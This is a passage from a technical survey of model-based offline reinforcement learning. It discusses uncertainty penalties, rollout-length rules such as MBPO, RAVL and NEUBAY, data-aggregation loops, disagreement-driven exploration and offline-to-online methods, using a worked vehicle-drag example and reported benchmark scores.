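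Singh attributes the shortfall to the design. The five predictors each share 89% of their parameters with the others, so their predictions can't differ on anything the shared part has missed. The program also feeds their average prediction back to all five at each step, which stops their differences from building up. Feeding each predictor its own output instead raised the 100-step figure from 4.6% to 33%. In Singh's own models, training five separate networks also brought the disagreement closer to the error, though it remained smaller.

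Each RWM-U predictor's own predicted spread was even worse, because of the training loss. The loss is the squared distance between a sample from the predicted distribution and the real outcome $y$. On average that is $(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$, which is smallest when the spread $\sigma$ is zero, however noisy the environment. RWM-U doesn't use this spread in its penalty. A method like MOPO, whose penalty is the predicted spread, would lose its protection if trained with the same loss.

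A larger $\lambda$ can compensate for disagreement that is too small by a constant factor, but no single $\lambda$ can compensate if the factor varies. To restore the right coverage, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 over 100 steps. Part of that increase doesn't count against the penalty, because the theory only requires it to bound the error of each step separately. Singh trained no policies, so how much the miscalibration reduces return is unknown.

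In the vehicle example, a penalty based on disagreement can fail even when disagreement ranks the errors correctly. If the earlier ReLU network, whose predicted drag keeps a slope of 0.2 beyond speed 1, replaces the quadratic, its disagreement with the linear model rises steadily with speed, as the true error does. Disagreement therefore ranks speeds beyond the data perfectly by error. But at the speed the linear model predicts for full throttle, the disagreement is 0.93 and the true error is 9.3. With any $\lambda$ below 5, the policy still chooses full throttle and earns −1.84. With $\lambda = 6$, it chooses a throttle of 0.075 and earns 0.49. Nothing in the penalised predictions indicates that such a small change in $\lambda$ separates failure from success.

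Recalibrating the uncertainty estimates only partly corrects them. *UNIQ* (2026) reports that the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task, and uses conformal calibration to set it from errors on held-out data. The method is model-free and applies the correction to values. Singh tried a similar correction on the robot model, with a separate multiplier for each rollout length. On the released model's own ten episodes, this restored 68% coverage, but large errors remained too common, with 84% of errors over 100 steps falling within two standard deviations instead of 95%. On episodes that a model had never seen, the multipliers worked in 72 of 180 cases. Conformal guarantees also require future cases to resemble the held-out ones, and an optimiser that steers towards unusual states breaks that condition.

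### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic method treats a good action that is missing from the data much like a bad one. This barely reduced the reward in the drag example, because the best speed was at the edge of the data. Suppose that fuel becomes cheaper, so that the reward is $v - 2a$. The best throttle is now 0.625, which gives a speed of 2.5 and a reward of 1.25. With the quadratic again as the second model, $\lambda = 1$ leads to a real reward of 1.21 and $\lambda = 5$ to 0.84. Full throttle, the choice with no penalty, earns 1.16. $\lambda = 5$ now does worse than $\lambda = 1$, although it did better before and the data, the models and $u$ have not changed.

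The best $\lambda$ varies even more across real tasks. Lu and colleagues searched automatically for the best settings for each D4RL walking dataset. Even among the datasets where the search selected the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, the best $\lambda$ ranged from 0.99 to 37.3. MOPO had tried only 1 and 5. Better settings raised the average score of essentially the same algorithm from 34.2 to 65.2, a larger gain than most new methods bring. Using the same settings for every dataset and adjusting $\lambda$ automatically gave an average of 49.0.

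*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that although penalties reduce overestimation, their need for careful tuning is a drawback. Its method, HiP3, prepares policies with different degrees of pessimism, then chooses among them by state once the agent is online and new data can inform the choice. Ni and colleagues drop explicit pessimism altogether in NEUBAY.

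Defenders of pessimism can reply that only someone who knows the real drag can see the missed opportunity. The same records, all at speeds up to 1, would also fit a vehicle that shakes itself apart at speed 2. Kidambi and colleagues formalise this argument by constructing environments in which the best policy spends a small share of its time at unrecorded states and actions. They prove that every offline algorithm, pessimistic or not, must lose at least a certain amount of return in these environments. Up to a logarithmic factor, their own method loses no more than that in the worst case. They add that in robotics and healthcare a badly designed exploratory action can do physical harm, so learning from safely collected records is worth some lost performance.

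The reply is a good one if the degree of caution is already set, but someone has to choose it. In their search, Lu and colleagues evaluated each candidate setting by running its policy in the simulator, and Rigter and colleagues did the same with their three candidates. On a physical plant or a hospital ward, trying a smaller $\lambda$ means letting a less cautious policy act, which is the untested action the method was meant to avoid.

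## How long imagined rollouts should be

A program can keep rollouts short instead of penalising uncertain regions. The policy then has fewer steps in which to reach those regions, and model errors have less time to compound. But most tasks last far longer than a few steps, so the program must estimate later rewards with a learned value function, which can also be wrong. Unlike the lower planning discount that Jiang and colleagues studied, a rollout limit doesn't reduce the weight of distant rewards and only replaces the model's estimate of them with the value function's.

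### Short rollouts from real states

Most recent methods that train a policy on short rollouts follow the design of MBPO, the online algorithm of Janner and colleagues. At every real time step, MBPO picks 400 states at random from those the agent has visited. From each one it runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps, drawing one of seven networks at random for each prediction. It stores the imagined transitions and trains soft actor-critic on them, with 20 to 40 updates per real step. MBPO can start a rollout at step 500 of an episode, but ME-TRPO's rollouts start at the beginning, so its model has to simulate 500 steps correctly before the policy can train on step 501.

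The theory behind the design weighs two errors. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's average error under the current policy. Let $J_k(\pi)$ be the return when the old policy acts in the real environment up to a branching point and the current policy then acts in the model for $k$ steps. With $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ and rewards of at most $r_{\max}$, Janner and colleagues' bound simplifies to

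$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_k(\pi) - 2 r_{\max} h \left( h\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi + k\,\epsilon_m \right).$$

The term with $\epsilon_\pi$ shrinks as rollouts get longer, because the estimate depends less on where the old policy went, while the term with $\epsilon_m$ grows with every imagined step. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the sum in brackets by $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi$ and raises it by $\epsilon_m$, so the extra step improves the bound when $\epsilon_m$ is below $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best length is 69 steps if the model's error is half the policy shift, and zero if the two are equal.

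Validation data measure the model's error only under the old policy. To account for the new policy, the worst-case version of the bound adds $2\epsilon_\pi$ to that error. The total always exceeds $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$, so under this version it is best not to use the model. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how fast the error grows in practice. They trained models on one policy's data, continued to optimise the policy, and recorded each model's loss on the new policies. The loss rose as the policies changed, but more slowly for models trained on more data. These results justify a rollout length above zero, but the bound is too loose to determine which length to use. With $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$, $\epsilon_m = 0.05$ and rewards of at most 1, the bound at 69 steps subtracts 1,690 from a return that cannot exceed 100.

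In experiments on the four-legged Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million. Updating soft actor-critic as often as MBPO, but without a model, made it learn only slightly faster, so most of the speedup came from the imagined data. On Hopper, the best schedule raised the rollout length $k$ from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping $k$ at 1 preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies than shorter ones, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

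Janner and colleagues concluded that an ensemble with short rollouts is enough to prevent model exploitation. When they tested their method, MBPO, on Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and on the other robots the model tended to underestimate the real return. This is good evidence for online training, where each round of new data corrects the model. It doesn't carry over to fixed datasets, on which Yu and colleagues found that MBPO scored well below the penalised MOPO.

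### Collapse with a perfect model

If MBPO performs poorly offline because nothing corrects the model's errors, a perfect model should solve the problem. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. Their main comparison was with MOBILE, a leading method that penalises transitions for which the ensemble's members imply different value updates. The true dynamics leave no uncertainty to penalise, so MOBILE, MOPO and similar methods all reduce to the same algorithm.

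That algorithm failed on most of the datasets. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the score fell from 112.6 with the learned model to 6.1 with the true dynamics. On all three Walker2d datasets, it fell from about 90 or more to below 8. Scores on HalfCheetah fell little except on the medium-expert data, where the score dropped from 108.2 to 84.9.

The cause is the combination of short rollouts with bootstrapping. Suppose that the dataset contains states A and B, that the policy moves from A to B to C to D, and that rollouts last two steps:

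- from A: A → B → C
- from B: B → C → D

Each arrow represents a bootstrapped update, where the value on the right helps set the value on the left. The rollout from A uses the value of C as a target, and the rollout from B updates it. The value of D serves as a target for C but is never updated, because no rollout continues from D. Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state, meaning that some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but none can reach it earlier.

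An error at D would do limited damage if it stayed the same size. But a neural network uses the same parameters for similar states, so raising the value of C tends to raise the value of D as well. Suppose that the network always puts D's value 2% above C's, and that each step earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the update is

$$V(C) \leftarrow 1 + 0.99 \times 1.02\, V(C) = 1 + 1.0098\, V(C).$$

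$V(C)$ starts at zero, reaches about 1.75 million after 1,000 updates and keeps growing, although the true value cannot exceed 100. Policy training makes this worse because it favours actions that lead to states with high estimated values, and states at the edge soon have the highest estimates.

The drag example has such states even if the learner knows the drag law exactly. With one-step rollouts from the recorded speeds, full throttle takes the vehicle from speed 1 to 1.9. Speeds between 1 and 1.9 then appear only as results of an action, so the learner never finds out what rewards follow from them. Longer rollouts leave a narrower range unexplored, from 1.9 to 2.54 with two steps and from 3.06 to 3.12 with five.

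When an agent trained online overvalues the states at the edge, it visits them in the real environment, and they become starting points for later rollouts, which helps correct the error. This may be why MBPO works well online with one-step rollouts. Offline training lacks this correction because a fixed dataset never supplies new starting points.

Sims and colleagues also checked whether exploitation of a learned model could explain the overestimation. When they trained an agent without a penalty on Walker2d's medium-expert data, the estimated values rose above $10^{10}$. With a discount factor of 0.99, values that high would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step, but the average imagined reward was 3.96, the same as the true average. On the HalfCheetah and Hopper datasets, the imagined rewards were slightly lower than the true ones, and no average was above 5.

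Sims and colleagues tested the cause directly on a toy problem in which a point moves around a plane. Full episodes last 30 steps, but the policy was trained on ten-step rollouts that started in a small central square and used the true dynamics. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to head for places it had never tried. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of reward. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values at only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task.

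These tests show that offline methods with short rollouts can fail even when the model has no errors, but they don't rule out model exploitation in other cases. The gap that Kurutach and colleagues found with Swimmer cannot have come from values at the edge, because they predicted return by summing imagined rewards over whole episodes, with no value estimate at the end.

### Pessimism about values

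Sims and colleagues' remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), leaves the dynamics model alone and trains an ensemble of value functions. Each member uses the lowest estimate in the ensemble as its target:

$$Q_n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s', a').$$

At states that receive updates, the ensemble's value functions learn similar values, so taking the minimum changes the estimate little. Edge-of-reach states receive no updates to bring the estimates together, so the lowest is usually well below the average. Ten value functions were enough on every dataset except Hopper's medium-expert data, which needed 30.

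RAVL takes this rule from EDAC, a model-free method, but the rule has a different effect on model rollouts. EDAC trains on recorded actions, so it penalises any action that differs much from those in the data. RAVL's rollouts contain the current policy's actions, so RAVL mainly penalises states that appear only at the end of a rollout. Its policy can therefore differ more from the recorded behaviour than EDAC's can.

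Averaged over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for each robot, the scores were:

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

When random data is included, RAVL averages 77.3 with a learned model, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC, which is model-free. RAVL's main advantage is therefore that it doesn't fail when the model improves. Its average gain over EDAC is small, although it is much larger on some HalfCheetah datasets.

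Penalties for model uncertainty have helped, which is surprising if short rollouts cause the trouble. Sims and colleagues suggest they helped by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions was 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27. These correlations support the idea but don't rule out that the penalties worked partly as intended.

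Sims and colleagues concede that learned models for the main benchmarks are already highly accurate, so the edge-of-reach problem dominates there. Elsewhere, it may occur together with model error. In their tests with image observations, they kept a penalty for model uncertainty because it improved RAVL's performance. In another example, *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a policy trained with MBPO and tries to make it more robust using rollouts that deliberately go beyond the usual states. The method worked when it cut off these rollouts wherever the ensemble's predictions disagreed. Without the cut-off, the policy did worse than the original, which the paper attributes to model exploitation.

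### Rollouts of several hundred steps

In NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues deal with unreliable values at the end of a rollout by making the end count for less. After $H$ imagined steps, the estimate for the starting state is

$$\underbrace{\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \hat{r}_{j}}_{\text{imagined rewards}} + \underbrace{\gamma^H Q(\hat{s}_H, \hat{a}_H)}_{\text{value at the end}} .$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, an error in the value estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Long rollouts therefore replace most of that estimate with imagined rewards. This helps if the model's rewards are less biased than the value function. That is plausible because the model learned its rewards from real transitions, while the value function learns partly from its own estimates.

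NEUBAY needs this protection because it has no penalty. Ni and colleagues illustrate their reason for dropping the penalty with two slot machines, or arms, only one of which has recorded data. The recorded arm pays out half the time. Predictions from an ensemble of reward models vary about ten times as much for the other arm, so an agent with a large enough penalty always plays the recorded arm, however good the other may be. The alternative is to maximise the average return over the ensemble using a policy with memory, which can try the unknown arm for a while and then decide which to play.

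Suppose the agent has 100 plays and judges the unknown arm correctly after trying it ten times. If that arm pays out 80% of the time, the agent earns 80 on average, while the pessimistic agent earns 50. If it pays out 20% of the time, the agent earns 2 from the trial and 45 afterwards, which is 3 less than the pessimistic agent. The argument depends on the agent being allowed to experiment after deployment. Where safety is critical, Ni and colleagues suggest bringing back the penalty.

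In realistic tasks, NEUBAY trains a recurrent network, whose internal state summarises the episode so far, on rollouts from 100 dynamics models. Each rollout uses one model throughout, so the policy can learn to recognise from experience which model it is in. In the drag example, keeping one model per rollout led a policy without memory to choose full throttle. A policy with memory could accelerate briefly and compare the result with both models' predictions. At a speed of 1.9, the straight line predicts a drag of 0.17 and the quadratic predicts 0.36. On the real vehicle, the policy would recognise the quadratic and settle at the best throttle, 0.1. Memory, like a penalty, would not help if every model in the ensemble were a straight line.

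Full-length rollouts would suffer too much from compounding error, so NEUBAY ends a rollout once the models' disagreement exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the dataset. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts were longer than a figure that ranged from 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Ni and colleagues also tried stricter limits, set at lower percentiles of the disagreement in the dataset. The table gives average normalised scores on D4RL's walking tasks and on those of NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data:

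| Percentile used as the limit | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 99.9 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 99 | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 90 | 22.5 | 16.7 |

Under stricter limits, the estimated values rose far above the returns that the policies earned, as expected under the edge-of-reach account. If model exploitation had been the main danger, these limits should have helped. Memory mattered less on these tasks. Without it, the method scored 75.8 on D4RL and 66.8 on NeoRL, and the NeoRL score was slightly better than the full method's. Memory was essential in the mazes, where removing it cut the average score on four tasks from 43.2 to 1.3.

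NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those leads were statistically significant. It did best where the data were poor or fairly varied. Ni and colleagues count it among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and, for medium-quality data, on 5 of 7 datasets with moderate coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. The best pessimistic method had a higher average than NEUBAY on every benchmark, by 3.5 points on D4RL's walking tasks, 8.6 on NeoRL's and 36 in the mazes.

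Adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. Penalties also helped on a few other datasets, each with a different coefficient, but lowered scores in the mazes. Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, so NEUBAY still needs the kind of tuning that makes pessimistic methods hard to use offline.

### Deciding where to stop

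Fixing the length amounts to assuming that the model is equally accurate everywhere. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, argue for asking where to trust a model, since its accuracy depends on the state. Their online algorithm, MACURA, modifies MBPO so that each rollout ends when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds a threshold. MACURA updates this threshold during training by taking the 95th percentile of the disagreement after the first imagined step, averaging it over training so far, and multiplying it by a factor that the user chooses.

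MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most of the simulated robots, especially Ant and Humanoid. Part of this advantage came from better exploration. MACURA added correlated noise to its real actions, while the version of MBPO in the main comparison acted without noise. Without this noise, MACURA did substantially worse on Humanoid.

Setting the user's factor too high let the policy exploit the model. Frauenknecht and colleagues were surprised that setting it too low also destabilised training. They suspect that strict limits restrict the imagined data to a narrow range of states, to which the value function then overfits. Edge-of-reach states could also contribute, since stricter limits shorten the rollouts.

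A threshold for single steps can also let through many small errors that add up, so MACURA caps rollouts at ten steps as well. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infoprop, which the same group later used on the Mini Wheelbot. Infoprop limits the accumulated loss of information instead. A single step may lose no more than the 99th percentile of the loss on real transitions. The whole rollout may lose no more than 100 times the 1st percentile, so it can last 100 steps only if nearly all of its predictions are among the model's most precise.

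On Hopper, Infoprop's rollouts of up to 100 steps stayed closer to the real distribution of states than MBPO's 11-step rollouts. A complete algorithm using Infoprop matched or beat MACURA on several robots. On Humanoid, however, learning was unstable even though the imagined data were excellent. Frauenknecht and colleagues think the value function was probably overfitting and losing its ability to learn from new data, so that once the rollouts improved, the value function limited performance rather than the model.

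Ni and colleagues compare these rules with three others: M2AC, which is online, and MOPP and TATU, which are offline. Most of them combine an uncertainty limit with a low cap:

| Method | A rollout stops when | Longest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| MBPO | it reaches a scheduled length | 1 to 25 steps |
| M2AC | its uncertainty is in the top 25% of the current batch | 10 |
| MACURA | disagreement passes a self-adjusting threshold | 10 |
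| Infoprop | one step or the whole rollout loses too much information | 100 |
| MOPP | uncertainty passes the dataset's 85th percentile | 16 |
| TATU | uncertainty passes a limit based on half the dataset's maximum | 5 |
| NEUBAY | disagreement passes the dataset's maximum | the whole episode |

Similar rules can apply to training the model itself. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trains a world model on its own multi-step predictions and stops each sequence when uncertainty becomes too high. It never stops a sequence before the fourth step, so the model always learns from several consecutive predictions.

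An uncertainty limit also makes the algorithm rely on the estimated value of the state where a rollout stops, even though no rollout continues from that state. In the drag example, with the straight line and the quadratic as the ensemble, the models' disagreement within the data never exceeds 0.017. A policy that holds the throttle at 0.08 stays below speed 1, so its rollout can run for the whole episode. From rest at full throttle, the rollout ends after two steps, and 98% of any error in the final value reaches the starting state. Policies that stay near the data therefore get the longest rollouts, while a policy that leaves the data still depends on an untrained value. Ni and colleagues advise users to watch for overestimated values and, if they appear, to lower the discount factor or the learning rate of the network's memory.

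### Model error against value error

The best rollout length depends on which is less accurate, the model or the value function. Suppose that the value at the end of a rollout is off by $\varepsilon$ and that the next imagined reward would be off by $e$. Stopping now contributes an error of up to $\gamma^H\varepsilon$ to the starting state's estimate. If the value function is equally inaccurate one step later, continuing for one more step contributes up to $\gamma^H e + \gamma^{H+1}\varepsilon$. The extra step lowers this limit when

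$$e < (1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon .$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra imagined step improves the value estimate as long as the error in its reward is less than 1% of the value function's error. Imagined rewards can therefore be off by up to 10 if the value function is off by 1,000, but by less than 0.05 if it is off by 5.

This helps reconcile the conflicting results. MBPO keeps collecting real data, which limits the value function's errors, so long rollouts help it little and can hurt it. RAVL controls the values directly, so it used rollouts of only one or five steps offline. NEUBAY has neither safeguard and fails when its rollouts are short. MOReL also uses rollouts of up to 500 steps, but it doesn't need an untrained estimate where the networks disagree because the value of HALT is known.

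Penalties also affect how much model error is acceptable in a long rollout, because they offset overestimated rewards. Ni and colleagues' method, ADM-v2, simulates entire episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Its long rollouts helped most with a strong penalty, and very long ones could lower performance when the penalty was weak.

However, longer rollouts cannot correct the model. In the straight-line model of the vehicle, an infinite rollout would remove the value function's error, but the policy would still choose full throttle.

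## Collecting data and corrections where the model is wrong

Penalties and rollout limits keep a policy away from the model's errors but don't correct them. Correcting them requires new information about the states where the model is wrong. An agent that keeps interacting with the real environment gets some of this information automatically, because when an exploit fails there, the resulting transitions become training data.

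### Why the exploits run out

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this process ends with a good policy. They apply the simulation lemma twice, once to the policy $\pi$ that the program computed in the model and once to any policy $\pi'$ that it ought to match. For known rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \gamma h^2\,(e_\pi + e_{\pi'}).$$

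Here $e_\pi$ is the model's average error, in total variation, over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits in the real environment. The planning error $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how much better $\pi'$ performs than $\pi$ in the model.

Suppose all the data come from one source, such as recordings of an expert pilot, and the model's average error on them is $e_D$. Let $c$ be the largest ratio of how often $\pi'$ visits a state-action pair to how often the pair occurs in the data. Then $e_{\pi'}$ is at most $c\,e_D$, and an engineer can keep $c$ small by recording data where good policies go. Nothing similar limits $e_\pi$, because nobody knows in advance where the optimised policy will go. Ross and Bagnell expect model exploitation to make $e_\pi$ large in practice.

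Their remedy extends DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method from imitation learning. In each round, half of the new data come from the exploration source and half from running the current policy, and the program refits the model to everything collected so far. The average error on the round's data is $e_\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}(e_D + e_\pi)$. Since $c$ is at least 1,

$$e_\pi + e_{\pi'} \;\le\; e_\pi + c\,e_D \;\le\; 2c\,e_\rho .$$

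The data now include the states the policy visits, so the model's errors there count. However, the program fits each model before the policy runs, so $e_\rho$ is the model's error on data it has not yet seen, and it is large when the policy finds a new exploit.

Ross and Bagnell close this gap with a result from online learning. A fitting method has no regret if its average error on each new batch approaches that of the single best model chosen in hindsight for all the batches. The difference typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ rounds. The policy can therefore keep finding large new errors only if no model in the class fits all the data. Refitting to all past data has no regret for linear models with suitable losses, but not for neural networks in general.

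The guarantee also requires good planning in most rounds and an exploration source that covers a good policy. Even then, the model error must be very small for the bound to be useful. With an effective horizon of 100, $c = 5$ and an average error of 0.0001, the loss can be as high as 9.9 out of 100. The guarantee applies to the best policy found in any round, or to a random mixture of all of them. It applies to the last policy only if the policies' behaviour converges.

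Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The method learned to hover and to fly a circling manoeuvre with each of three exploration sources. When they collected all the data from a fixed source, hovering worked well with only one of the three. An older method that used expert data only in the first round improved at first but then stopped. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the shrinking share of exploration data, because the model can end up fitting the states its own policies visit at the expense of that data.

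In the drag example, a straight line does not meet the condition on the model class. Suppose that, after a run at full throttle, half of the records come from the original speeds and half from the real steady speed of 3.16. The best line through them has a slope of 0.36, and the new policy chooses no throttle. With any straight line, the predicted reward rises or falls steadily with the throttle, so further rounds can only switch the policy between full throttle and none. With a ReLU network, the policy also chooses full throttle at first. Once the network is fitted to the records from that run, its predicted drag rises so steeply beyond speed 1 that the predicted reward is highest at a throttle of about 0.1.

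### What the loop costs

Even with the better model, the learner discovers the drag only by driving at full throttle, which may crash a physical machine. Learning can also take many rounds of data collection. In Ross and Bagnell's analysis of environments with finitely many states, the required number of rounds grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 16.

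Each round also requires planning in the new model. Vemula, Song and colleagues (2023), in *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL*, point out that the number of simulated steps needed to find the optimal policy can grow exponentially with the horizon. Their method improves the policy only at states drawn from the exploration source, so the number of steps grows polynomially instead. The method still relies on that source to cover the states a good policy visits.

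The loop can also become unstable if both the policy and the model change a lot in each round. A large change to the policy takes it away from the data behind the current model, and a large change to the model can mislead the policy. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe training as a game in which one player improves the policy and the other fits the model to the data that the policy produces. They compared four schedules on simulated robot tasks:

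| Policy update | Model update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| full optimisation | full refit to the latest policy's data | no consistent progress |
| small step | small step | slow, with large fluctuations |
| small step | full refit to recent data | fast and steady |
| full optimisation | gradual change, using all data so far | steady, somewhat slower |

The last schedule is essentially Ross and Bagnell's. Keeping old data prevents the model from changing too abruptly, but it is a drawback if the environment changes. The schedule that used recent data recovered faster when Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the length of a robot's forearm during training, but the schedule that kept all the data recovered faster when they moved the targets instead.

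A policy may need only a small amount of data it collects itself. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, trained DreamerV3 agents on 31 tasks, then trained new agents on all the data the first agents had collected. The new agents often did worse because their policies developed differently and exploited model errors that the first agents had never encountered, and so had never corrected.

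Letting the new agents collect about 10% of the data themselves brought their performance back to the original level. An adaptive rule lowered the self-collected share to an average of 5.67% by collecting data only when the model's loss on the agent's test runs was at least 1.35 times its loss on stored data. That figure excludes the test runs, which also take place in the real environment. Some agents still did worse when they trained with the original agent's world model, so model error was not the only cause of the gap.

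### Seeking out disagreement

An agent that collects data with a pessimistic policy learns little about the regions it avoids. In the cheap-fuel version of the drag example, the best speed is 2.5, but with a penalty coefficient of 5 the vehicle settles at 1.06, so its new records come from speeds that the existing data already nearly cover. An exploring agent reverses the sign of the penalty and earns a reward for reaching states where the models disagree.

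*Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) uses an ensemble of dynamics models to plan towards states where the models' predictions disagree. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) uses the variance of an ensemble's predictions as the only reward. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) applies this reward to rollouts inside a world model. Its agent, Plan2Explore, can therefore look for states that it expects to be informative, whereas an agent rewarded for surprise after the event returns to states it has already learned about.

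Ensemble disagreement is a better guide to where to collect data than prediction error because randomness alone doesn't keep it high. An agent given a bonus for prediction error may watch coin tosses forever, whereas the models in an ensemble trained on enough tosses agree on the average, so a bonus for disagreement disappears. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) prove in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a class of such bonuses falls to zero as the agent becomes certain about the dynamics and rewards.

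Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, combine the bonus with the task reward, maximising $r + \lambda u$ where MOPO maximises $r - \lambda u$. Just as a sufficient penalty makes the predicted return a lower bound, a sufficient bonus makes it an upper bound, $J^+(\pi) \ge J(\pi)$. The policy $\pi_n$ with the highest bound then satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_n) \;\le\; J^+(\pi_n) - J(\pi_n),$$

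and the right-hand side is small unless $\pi_n$ visits uncertain states. So each episode either goes nearly as well as possible or produces informative data. Sukhija and colleagues prove that the average shortfall per episode tends to zero for Gaussian process models under standard assumptions. On a real radio-controlled car, their method learned a difficult parking manoeuvre in 20 episodes. The argument needs a reliable $u$ as much as MOPO's does.

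Exploration can also waste data on parts of the environment that don't matter for the task. In Chen and Shi's experiments, agents trained offline on pure exploration data usually did well, but they did much worse on two hard tasks: making a four-legged robot run, and picking up and placing an object. A mixture of task reward and exploration bonus worked better for the running robot. Expert data alone made offline training worse because the data showed only a few ways of doing the task.

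### Exploring where recovery is possible

*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RECON, an imitation method that trains two policies. The agent has expert demonstrations instead of a reward, and a discriminator network produces a score $D$ for how closely its behaviour resembles the expert's. The main policy maximises $D - 10u$, where $u$ is the ensemble's disagreement. A separate explorer maximises $D + 10uG$, where $G$ estimates whether the main policy could recover from the state at the end of the explorer's imagined rollout. RECON computes $G$ by running the main policy from that state for a few imagined steps and checking whether its behaviour becomes expert-like again.

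In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps, in 15 bursts of ten. The shared world model trains on data from both policies, but only the main policy is used after training. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared RECON with CMIL, which trains the same kind of cautious policy without an explorer, so the difference mostly reflects the data they collect. With the explorer, success in a maze rose from 41% to 100%, and the return on a running task rose from 421 to 594. Success on a handle-pressing task fell from 75% to 70%, and both methods almost always failed at hammering. These results are averages over only three training runs.

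Removing $G$ lowered later performance, most clearly on the running and maze tasks. This supports the idea that an agent with limited data should learn to recover from small deviations before exploring further. But $G$ comes from the same world model that exploration is meant to correct, and a wrong model may predict a recovery that is impossible. "Recoverable" here also means able to return to expert-like behaviour, so the exploration may still be physically unsafe.

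### From offline training to interaction

Many agents first train offline and then interact with the environment for a limited time. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) reports initial experiments in which a pessimistic policy improved most when the online task matched the offline data, while an optimistic one adapted better when the dynamics and rewards had changed.

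The paper's method, HiP3, trains its range of policies offline with different balances between two separate objectives, high predicted return and low uncertainty. It then tries them briefly on the new task and keeps the best few. At each online step, a contextual bandit, a simple algorithm that learns which option works best in which situation, chooses one of these policies for the current state, and HiP3 updates only that policy.

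After 100,000 online steps, HiP3's average normalised score over 12 walking datasets was 88.6 on the original tasks and 77.3 on versions with altered gravity, friction, noise and rewards. The next best method in the main comparison, MBPO, scored 71.9 and 59.4 with no offline training. HiP3 did less well where the offline data contained expert behaviour. With Walker2d's medium-expert data, it scored 79.3 on the original task, while Cal-QL, a model-free method, scored 109.6.

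An agent that keeps a range of policies still learns by failing. Its performance drops at the start of online training, and its initial trials take place on the new task. Using offline data instead of these trials to rank the policies lowered the average on four altered tasks only slightly, from 82.1 to 78.4.

### Repairing a model from preferences

When further interaction with the real system is too dangerous or expensive, people may still be able to recognise mistakes in imagined rollouts. Someone who cannot fly a helicopter can see that it shouldn't pass through a wall. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' RENEW method (July 2026) uses such judgements to correct the dynamics model itself. An annotator compares two imagined trajectories and picks the more physically realistic one. Annotators are asked about realism rather than task success, because they might otherwise prefer a trajectory in which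 a robot reaches its goal sooner by going through a wall.

The model's log-likelihood for a trajectory $\sigma$ is

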